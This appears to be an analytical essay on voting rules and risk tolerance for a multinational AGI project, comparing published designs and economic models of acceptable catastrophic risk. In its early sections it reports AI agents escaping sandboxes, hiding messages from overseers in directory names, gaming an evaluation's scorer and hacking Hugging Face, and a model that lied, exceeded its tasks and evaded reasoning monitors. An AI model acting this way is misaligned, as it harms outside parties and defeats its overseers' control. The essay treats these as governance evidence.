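# How an international AGI project would combine its member states' risk tolerance when deciding to train or deploy a system

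## The decision to train further or deploy, and the terms used here

An international AGI project is a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments fund and oversee together. No such project exists, though researchers have proposed several. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note containing one such proposal, defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially every economically useful task people do, and do it more cheaply. Governments would work towards AGI in stages. They would train a system, test it, decide whether to train it further or begin a more capable one, and decide at some point whether to deploy it. They would then face the same choices over its successor. Each choice carries some chance of catastrophe, and the governments may differ widely in how much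 risk they will accept, so the project needs a rule for combining their separate answers into a single yes or no.

Definitions of catastrophe vary. The draft treaty that Forethought attaches to its proposal calls a system safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as the use of novel bioweapons. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes a longer list from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, which also includes cyberattacks and serious economic disruption. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the same company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. A government that counts a severe economic shock as a catastrophe will report a higher probability than one that counts only extinction, even if the two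 agree on every fact, so members would have to agree on a definition before comparing their estimates. The narrower sense, meaning loss of human control or an attack with mass casualties, up to and including extinction, matters more for votes on training and deployment, because governments can still respond to economic disruption after it happens.

Governments should decide, rather than the company that builds the system, mostly because of who bears the risk. A loss of control would affect people beyond the company's customers and its home country, and most of them have no say in what the company does. An opinion column, The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, argues, without assuming bad faith, that a technology with this reach should not depend solely on a few firms' internal policies and the competitive pressure on them. That pressure is itself a reason for governments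 to decide. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI before he resigned in September 2026, describes developers who worry about the technology but fear slowing down because another company or country could pull ahead. OpenAI has conceded part of this argument. In a blog post that Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes, the company wrote that whether to pursue AI that improves itself autonomously must depend on human control and on "informed democratic choices".

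None of that shows that several governments would do better than one. Forethought argues that coalition members constrain each other, which makes an AI-enabled dictatorship in any one country less likely, and that pooled resources could give them a lead long enough to pause for a few months at a crucial point. Forethought is tentative about these benefits and concedes that decisions would be more bureaucratic, which could produce the kind of incompetence that leads to an AI takeover, and that having more participants makes secrets harder to keep. Political support is also limited. In September 2026 twenty countries and the European Union asked members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution for AI, but The Indian Express noted that the United States, China and India did not sign. The request concerned overseeing developers, which is less ambitious than building AGI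 jointly.

### Scaling and deployment

A *scaling decision* is a decision to train a system further or to start training a more capable one. A *deployment decision* is a decision to put a trained system to use, inside or outside the project. The definition includes internal use because a developer's own staff usually work with a system well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

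Training a system further needs a vote, as deploying it does, because a system can cause harm before its release. In July 2026, a group of unreleased OpenAI models harmed a company that had no part in testing them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May. The company had begun reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on several research models it did not intend to release. It had set up many of the training environments so that the agents (running copies of a model that act through software tools) could not reach the internet or each other. On May 12 an agent left a note in Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later another agent got the same service to send a request to the open internet. An internal team noticed some of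 this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know about it. When they rebuilt Artifactory, they wiped the agents' message board without understanding what it was, and then let cybersecurity evaluations resume.

One of those evaluations, ExploitGym, requires a model to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks rebuilt the message board within days, this time by hiding messages in directory names. On July 10, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. By July 11, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws, and on July 12 they collected more credentials from servers in four regions. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16,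 and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account that supports the main points. It reports on six days the three spent at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In his own summary, published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they spent the following days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

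The damage was far from catastrophic. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers. The timing matters for a voting rule because the break-in happened during an evaluation, after the decision to train and before any decision to release. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind it, so a project that voted only on public release would have had no occasion to vote on that model. Training was part of the cause, because during one of the runs that produced the model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits, and the rewards reinforced this behavior.

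One could reasonably reply that OpenAI's laboratory security failed and that the remedy is better security. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to these evaluations. When it later tested a model with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more. But somebody still has to judge, before training continues, whether the security is good enough, and that judgement is a scaling decision. OpenAI has since moved towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe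 in a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match their rigour.

### How a developer decides today

At present, the developer decides whether to train a system further and whether to deploy it. OpenAI made several decisions of each kind in the second half of 2026, all under its own rules.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest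 models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It resumed training on October 1 and announced this on October 23 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw*, 2026).

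The clearest deployment decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. It scrapped that version and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI again rated the danger itself. Its assessment, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), was that the new model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and is the first the company has released with a "High" rating for AI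 self-improvement. In some tests the model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model.

These episodes show that a developer can stop, even at considerable harm to itself. In them, one organisation estimated the risk, chose how much of it to accept and declared when its conditions had been met. An internal advisory group may review these determinations, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation oversees them. Outsiders have had access on terms that OpenAI set. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, although the first note on the message board dates from May. In October the same two organisations reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's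 internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Outside assessors have gained more access since then. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even with full access, the assessors could only examine and report, and OpenAI would still decide whether to train or release a system. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed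 out that nothing assures the public that a developer will give itself enough time, and that market pressure will partly determine how long it waits.

### Risk estimates and risk tolerances

Governments voting together would need to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Inside one company, the same people can do both and may never need to distinguish them. A *risk estimate* is the probability of catastrophe that someone assigns to a proposed step. A *risk tolerance* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a given government would still approve the step. A government with estimate *p* and tolerance *t* votes yes if *p* ≤ *t* and no otherwise.

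Public statements about AI risk include both estimates and tolerances, often side by side. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an estimate. Altman was describing his tolerance when, as The Indian Express reports, he told Fortune that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable. Both figures cover a period of years, but a project would need figures for each training run or release.

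Governments can split over a training run because they estimate its risk differently or because they tolerate different levels of risk. The reason affects whether further tests could resolve the split. Suppose that governments A and B both tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe from the run. A estimates the risk at 0.5% and votes yes, while B estimates it at 3% and votes no. Further tests might bring their estimates together. Now suppose that C and D both estimate the risk at 1%, but C tolerates only 0.1% and votes no, while D tolerates 5% and votes yes. Further tests will settle their dispute only if their estimate falls to 0.1% or below, or rises above 5%.

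Agreement can mislead in the same way. If one government estimates the risk at 0.05% and tolerates 0.1%, and another estimates it at 4% and tolerates 5% (these figures are also invented), both vote yes, even though the second thinks the step is 80 times as dangerous as the first does.

### The vocabulary of decision rules

The *quota* is the number or share of votes needed to approve a step. Under *unanimity*, every member must approve. A *majority* rule requires more than half of the votes, and a *supermajority* rule sets a quota above one half but below unanimity, such as two thirds. If a project had nine members with one vote each, unanimity would require nine votes, a majority five, and a two-thirds supermajority six.

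*Weighted voting* gives members unequal numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what each has invested, as in Forethought's proposal. A minority of the members, or even a single member, may then hold a majority of the votes.

A *technical board* is a group of experts who estimate the risk of a proposed step. Depending on its powers, it may advise the governments, veto a step or make the decision itself.

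The *effective threshold* is the highest estimated risk at which the project can proceed, given its decision rule and its members' risk tolerances. It can therefore change when a government joins or leaves, even if the quota stays the same.

The *default* is what happens when the members reach no decision. Training might stop until they agree to resume it, or it might continue until they agree to stop it. OpenAI now has a small-scale version of the default to stop. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

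A decision rule has *adequate caution* if it seldom approves a step whose true risk exceeds what the project could justify to everyone exposed to it, including people whose governments have no vote. The true risk may differ from every member's estimate.

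## What published designs say about who decides

Forethought calls its proposed project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system. The proposal assigns votes and quotas in unusual detail, so it helps show how a decision rule might work in practice. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong and published them to invite criticism.

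### Intelsat for AGI

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later, and so could companies, but the companies would not get votes.

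In Forethought's proposal, a country's share of the votes would match its share of ownership, which it would buy by investing. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The proposal would reserve another 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages.

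Under Forethought's design, most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. "Major decisions" would need more than that. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model), which company to hire as developer, and whether to amend the treaty. Further training is not on the list. Members would instead adopt, by supermajority, a responsible scaling policy for development, which is a written commitment about which tests and safeguards must come before more capable systems.

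Someone still has to decide whether a policy's conditions have been met. Suppose the policy requires the project to stop training once a system can evade its monitors, but the test results are ambiguous. Forethought does not say who would then decide. Its design seems to leave the decision to the United States, because every decision not on the list passes by simple majority.

The list of major decisions also includes enforcing the project's agreements, which could cover the scaling policy. That would probably make things worse, because a supermajority requirement protects cautious members when the vote is to proceed but works against them when the vote is to stop. If enforcement takes two thirds of the votes, members holding just over a third can keep a training run going after it has breached the policy.

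The design has a similar gap for training outside the project. Members would agree not to train their own models with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training) without the project's approval, and to accept oversight to check that the models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Approving a run above that limit is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could apparently approve one by an American company even if every other member objected.

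The proposal also doesn't assign anyone to estimate risk. It mentions an expert committee once, as a way to decide, if necessary, whether the project has reached AGI.

### How many allies the United States would need

Forethought's proposal gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty at the end requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the treaty's version, whether the allies have any say over deployment depends on which equity counts towards the total.

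If its full voting share counts, the United States has 52 of 100 votes and needs almost 15 more for a two-thirds majority. The other eight founders have 15 votes in total, so the United States would need either practically all of them or some support from countries that joined later.

But probably not all of the equity counts. Companies get no votes, and equity that nobody has bought presumably has none either. Forethought also lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that the 10% set aside for countries in good standing gives no votes to those that stay outside. On the project's first day, then, only the founders might vote, and the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or about 78%, enough to deploy a system without any ally's support. The table shows these cases and two in between, all calculated from Forethought's equity shares.

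| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | none |
| Founders, plus the 10% for countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Founders, plus the 23% on sale, if countries buy all of it | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All equity | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States, with 52 votes, could make major decisions alone until the total passed 78 votes, since 52 is two thirds of 78. For the total to pass 78, countries other than the founders would have to hold more than 11 votes. American power would therefore be greatest at the start, before other countries had invested, and the draft treaty would let the United States preserve it. Turning away a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules is a major decision, as is amending the treaty, and the United States could do both alone with its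 initial 78% of the votes.

Forethought clearly does not intend this, because it describes the rule for major decisions as a meaningful constraint on American power. The most likely explanation is a gap in the drafting. Forethought defends the overall distribution of power in a footnote, which also appears in the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*. It concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population but suggests that the United States might not accept less influence. The footnote does not specify which equity counts.

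The version in the summary avoids the problem. Six founders would have to agree whatever the vote total, so any four could block a deployment. The United States could still block a deployment alone, because all the other members combined would have at most 48 of the 100 votes. No other founder would have a veto merely by being a founder.

The reasons for weighting votes have little to do with risk. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. It argues against one vote per person because a country could then gain power by rapidly growing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It argues against one vote per country because each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. These are reasonable worries about who holds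 power after AGI, but they don't settle whose risk tolerance should prevail before it. A government that has paid for half of the project may be more careful with it or more eager for a return, and we can't tell which from its investment alone.

### The original Intelsat

Intelsat dates from 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own and run a satellite system together. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), each member's share of the vote depended on its expected use of the system, estimated mainly from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote. Its share would shrink as more countries joined, but never below 50.5%, so no decision could pass without its support.

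For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members, which it could not get without at least some Europeans. At its original share, this amounted to a quota of 72.6%. Because the requirement was stated as "the United States plus 12.5%", Washington always needed allies, however large its own share, a feature that Forethought's draft treaty lacks.

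The Europeans could not block every decision indefinitely, however. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share of votes required for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and satellite launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so they could supply it without the Europeans. A launch is the nearest thing in Intelsat's business to a deployment decision. Making approval easier after a long disagreement may be sensible for satellites, where delay is expensive and a failed launch destroys one satellite. In an AGI project, the same rule would lower the threshold for approval even if members still thought the system was dangerous. Forethought's AGI proposal has no such rule, and anyone borrowing from Intelsat has good reason to leave it out.

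In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. An AGI project could not count on doing the same and worry less about its quota, because it is harder to compromise on whether to start a training run than on a contract, where members who disagree can split the money.

In 1973 the members replaced the interim rules with definitive agreements, which capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the details, though it is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models. On matters of substance, the board needed two thirds of the weighted votes or the agreement of all but three of its members. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other board members joined it. Treaty changes went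 to an assembly in which each state had one vote, and needed the support of either two thirds of the states, together holding two thirds of the investment, or 85% of the states. This is close to the double requirement in Forethought's summary.

America's allies in Intelsat did gain power, but they had to wait for it. Forethought proposes the same sequence for an AGI project, with interim rules that would last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. It argues that people will design better institutions with more time to think and AGI to help them. But every decision on the way to AGI would fall under the interim rules, when the American share is largest. Intelsat's allies lost little by waiting, because the satellites they worried about in 1964 could not do irreversible harm before 1973.

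### Kill switches and split weights

A member's vote is of limited use if the country that hosts the computers can ignore it. Forethought therefore adds two physical controls, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Neither control appears in the draft treaty.

The first is a set of kill switches for the project's datacentres, which the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to. Half of the datacentre capacity would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Forethought does not say whether one founder could stop the project alone. If any leader can shut down every datacentre, the project needs the continuing consent of all nine founders, and the voting rule matters much less than it seems to. If the leaders have to act together, the switches add little to a vote. A switch might also work only on datacentres in the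 country of the leader who uses it.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches. A footnote describes a milder variant that Lukas Finnveden suggested, in which each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought that others were breaking the agreement. One founder acting alone could then slow the project but probably not stop it. Forethought does not say how large the fractions would be, but if they matched the founders' equity, the eight smaller founders could together destroy about 22% of the chips.

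Destroying chips is also a poor substitute for a no vote. The switches are meant for when a member breaks the agreement. Forethought does not say whether a government could also use them to stop a training run that the others had properly approved but that it considered far too dangerous. Even if it could, it would have to choose between doing nothing and destroying expensive equipment that it partly owns, when it would probably want a few months of further testing.

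The other control concerns the model's weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that they could be decrypted only if two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing as one possible method, which would hide the decryption key in a curve. For a rule of six out of nine, the curve would be a polynomial of degree five, the key would be the point where it crosses the vertical axis, and each founder would hold one other point on it. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about the key, because five points are compatible with every possible key.

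This control would give each of the nine founders, including the United States, an equal say regardless of equity. Any six of the others could decrypt the weights without the United States, and any four founders could block decryption. For any decision that requires decrypting the weights, this control would therefore give the United States less power than the voting rules do.

Forethought does not say whether the project would encrypt a model's weights again after each training run or leave them readable to the company doing the work. A developer cannot train a model further while its weights are unreadable. If the project encrypted them again each time, every new run on the same model would need six founders, even though Forethought's voting rules seem to leave that choice to the United States. If the project decrypted them once and left them readable, the founders could no longer use encryption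 to control later runs. Encryption also would not prevent the project from training a new and more capable model from scratch, which does not need the old weights.

### CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 European blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), divides the work differently, between politicians who decide and experts who advise. The institution would include EU countries and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Its purpose is broader than AGI. It would do research on trustworthy AI, and CFG wants it to be able to build the world's most advanced AI systems one day.

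In CFG's blueprint, a Member Representative Board, with one political representative per country, would approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". Unlike Forethought, CFG clearly gives governments at least some training decisions. A separate Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would make recommendations on both scaling and dissemination. The PDF of the blueprint, but not the web version, describes how the representatives might vote. Investment could determine part of each country's voting power, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A representative of the European Commission might break ties, though this would help only with decisions that need a simple majority, because a tied vote falls short of a supermajority.

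The membership chapter of CFG's *Building CERN for AI* suggests a stricter rule for strategic decisions, which would need a supermajority of the full members and another of the founders. It leaves the exact threshold to later negotiations among the founders. Its examples of strategic decisions are changes to operations and to the policy on expansion. CFG does not say whether a large training run would count as strategic or merely major, or who would decide whether a run is "significant" enough to reach the politicians at all. The institution's directors would keep all the day-to-day decisions, and a series of training runs, none of them significant alone, could produce a much more capable system.

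It is also unclear whether the expert board would be only advisory. According to CFG, the representatives approve scaling decisions that the board proposes. If nobody else may propose one, the board could effectively veto a training run by not proposing it. If the directors can go to the representatives without the board, the experts only advise. The experts would also help write a safety framework, with standards that tighten as capabilities grow, and audit how well the institution follows it, but the representatives would have the final say over its contents.

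CFG expects that the rules may have to change, so it proposes a governance plan with pre-agreed triggers that bring new checks into force when, for example, the stakes of releasing a model have become much larger. This seems wise, since members will find it easier to agree on a stricter rule before they know which of them it will frustrate. CFG would also allow the institution to discipline and even expel members for deliberately obstructing its mission, which could work against cautious governments. A government that votes against every large training run because it considers the risk too high may look obstructive to those who want to proceed, and CFG does not explain how to distinguish such votes from deliberate obstruction.

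According to Forethought's overview, CERN gives each member state one vote, tries to reach consensus first and normally decides by simple majority. The designs above that are named after CERN do not use these voting rules.

### MAGIC

An earlier design is much more cautious. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training models above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 floating-point operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe versions of systems about as capable as those of 2023 and, if it succeeded, slowly move to more capable ones. If a system was "not proven safe", MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs.

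So the default is to stop, and those who want to continue have to justify it. Forethought and CFG do not commit to a default as clearly. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge whether a system has been proven safe, and they give no voting rule. Another 2023 paper proposing MAGIC, *Taking control*, is slightly more specific about who decides. It would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it would be safe and beneficial, but does not make clear whether both groups must agree, or how many of the leaders must.

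Even under such a strict standard, the members would probably still need a voting rule, because I doubt that anyone can prove a system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves acknowledge a lack of substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures. With a real proof, every government would estimate the risk at zero and could approve the system, however little risk it tolerated. Without one, the members would see evidence that leaves some chance of catastrophe. Some would call it proof and others would not, partly because they tolerate different amounts of risk, so the disagreement that a vote is supposed to resolve would become a disagreement over the meaning of "proven".

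Some members might not see the evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work, to keep dangerous research secret. They argue that the others would still gain economically and be safer. Those benefits may be enough to make a country join, but a government that hasn't seen the evidence would be badly placed to judge whether MAGIC should continue.

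The paper cites CERN and the fusion project ITER as examples of scientific facilities under shared control, but their voting rules are quite different, so they do not fill the gap. ITER weights votes by contribution, which gives Europe 45.6% and each of the other six members 9.1%, but it requires unanimity on the budget, new members and several other matters.

### A board that can refuse a training run

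One recent design does specify who would approve training, although it is for a single country. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, particularly whether to train new models and whether to expand a system's permissions. Decisions about permissions would cover many deployment decisions inside the project.

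She also separates the people who estimate the risk from those who manage it. At each checkpoint in development, a dedicated monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the project could not move to the next stage without an affirmative safety case. Both technical staff and the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. Staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping, so that the leadership heard about a problem before it became unacceptable.

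An international project could borrow nearly all of this design, but would have difficulty setting the risk threshold beyond which development must halt. In a national project, one government can choose the threshold and give it to the board, whereas nine governments would first have to agree on one. A government that tolerates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe has little reason to give its vote to experts who will apply a limit of 5% (both figures are invented).

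## How much catastrophic risk a government might accept, and why answers differ

A government's risk tolerance depends on what it expects to gain from a step and what it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose that a training run either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. Let *B* be the gain from success and *L* the loss from catastrophe, both measured against not proceeding. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the run brings an expected loss of *p* × *L* and an expected gain of (1 − *p*) × *B*, so the government should proceed if

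*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

The two sides are equal when *p* is *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is therefore the government's risk tolerance, *t*:

*t* = *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The risk a government tolerates depends only on the ratio between *B* and *L*. It has to decide how many times larger the loss from a catastrophe would be than the benefit from success, but it doesn't have to put a dollar value on human extinction. If it decides the loss would be 99 times larger, so that *B* is 1 and *L* is 99 (invented figures), it tolerates a risk of up to 1%.

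A project that decides not to proceed now may still proceed later. Suppose that it could have nearly the same success a year later, after more safety work. Proceeding today then gains only the head start. If the head start is worth 0.05 instead of 1, the government's risk tolerance falls to about 0.05%, even though it hopes for as much from AGI as before. Published calculations of acceptable risk differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from whether they compare building a system now with building it later or with never building it.

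### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, puts economic values on the gain and the loss. He imagines an AI that raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. He counts death as zero welfare, so *L* is all the welfare people would have had without the AI, and *B* is the extra welfare they would have with it. His cutoff is one minus the ratio of welfare without the AI to welfare with it, which is equivalent to the formula above.

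The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Jones fits the model to the United States, where a year of life is worth about six times an average person's annual consumption, and assumes that 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk he finds worth taking in four scenarios. In two of them, explosive growth immediately makes consumption infinite.

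| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%, because Americans are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility. Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, raising the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life directly offset a risk of death and aren't limited by that ceiling. Two governments could therefore agree on every number in a risk report and still accept very different levels of risk, because one expects AGI to make its people richer and the other expects it to cure their diseases.

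Poorer countries should accept more risk in this model, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Jones makes this point in general terms about poor countries and low-income Americans, and his equation allows a rough calculation. With γ at 2, 10% growth and no change in mortality, a country that consumes half as much per person as the United States has a cutoff of 10%, about twice the American one. This assumes that AI would speed up growth equally in both countries, which is doubtful if one of them owns most of the project. The nine founders in Forethought's proposal are all fairly rich, so income would probably divide them less than it would the members of a project that included India.

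Jones also has a simpler model, in which the AI carries a constant risk each year it runs and a society chooses when to stop. He calls the annual risk figures "completely made up". With γ at 1 and a 1% annual risk, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a 2% annual risk, it is best never to start. Two governments with identical values could therefore reach opposite decisions because their risk estimates differ slightly, and each might wrongly conclude that the other was reckless or timid.

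Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out a good deal. Spending on safety could lower the risk, so it may be better to delay. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse and would want lower cutoffs. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include the option of pausing. A correction from August 2025 fixed an error in the code and found that pausing is best in some cases. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another extension, adopts Jones's assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI but calls it "a big if". An international project would try to make that assumption true, at least among its members.

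### Waiting for a safer system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much higher figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his simplest model, he compares launching a superintelligent system immediately with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. People would lose 40 years if the launch killed everyone and gain 1,360 if it succeeded, so launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

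Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, and Bostrom goes on to let safety improve while people wait. Delay now has a benefit, because the launch becomes safer, and a cost, because people die before it happens. He gives an equation for the best launch date, and rearranging it gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

*t* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the formula gives the familiar tolerance of 97%. If it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the tolerance falls to about 19%. At 50% a year it is about 3.4%, and at 90% a year about 1%. So the same assumptions that seem to justify a 97% risk justify only a few percent or less when safety research is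 going well. A government's tolerance should therefore depend on how much its scientists think they could learn in the next year.

Bostrom thinks that safety work would go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because researchers could then study the system itself. His more detailed models often recommend reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. An international project that followed this advice would accept more risk in early scaling decisions than in the final deployment decision. The weakness of this advice is that his models assume the danger comes at launch. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and a much more capable system could do damage at that stage too.

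Age also affects risk tolerance, because people with fewer years left lose less if the launch fails and are more likely to die waiting. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the rearranged formula gives a tolerance of about 24% for a population with 30 years left on average and about 15% for one with 50. Age has a smaller effect than either the rate of safety progress or the curvature in Jones's model. Sick people have the same reason to hurry as old people. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth doesn't necessarily make them more patient.

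Häggström's *Full speed ahead* reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is not objecting because he is young enough to wait. A more important limitation, which Bostrom states himself, is that he considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that he would not defend this as the correct stance, all things considered. He also concedes that an anti-ageing breakthrough without AGI could justify waiting as long as 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely one is.

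Bostrom also worries that leaders who are neither very old nor very sick may always prefer to wait a few more decades before launching, and that their successors may do the same. Competition would normally prevent this, but he thinks it could happen under a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much risk remains, since a body would be right to keep postponing a launch with a 20% chance of extinction.

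### Rivals, shares and future people

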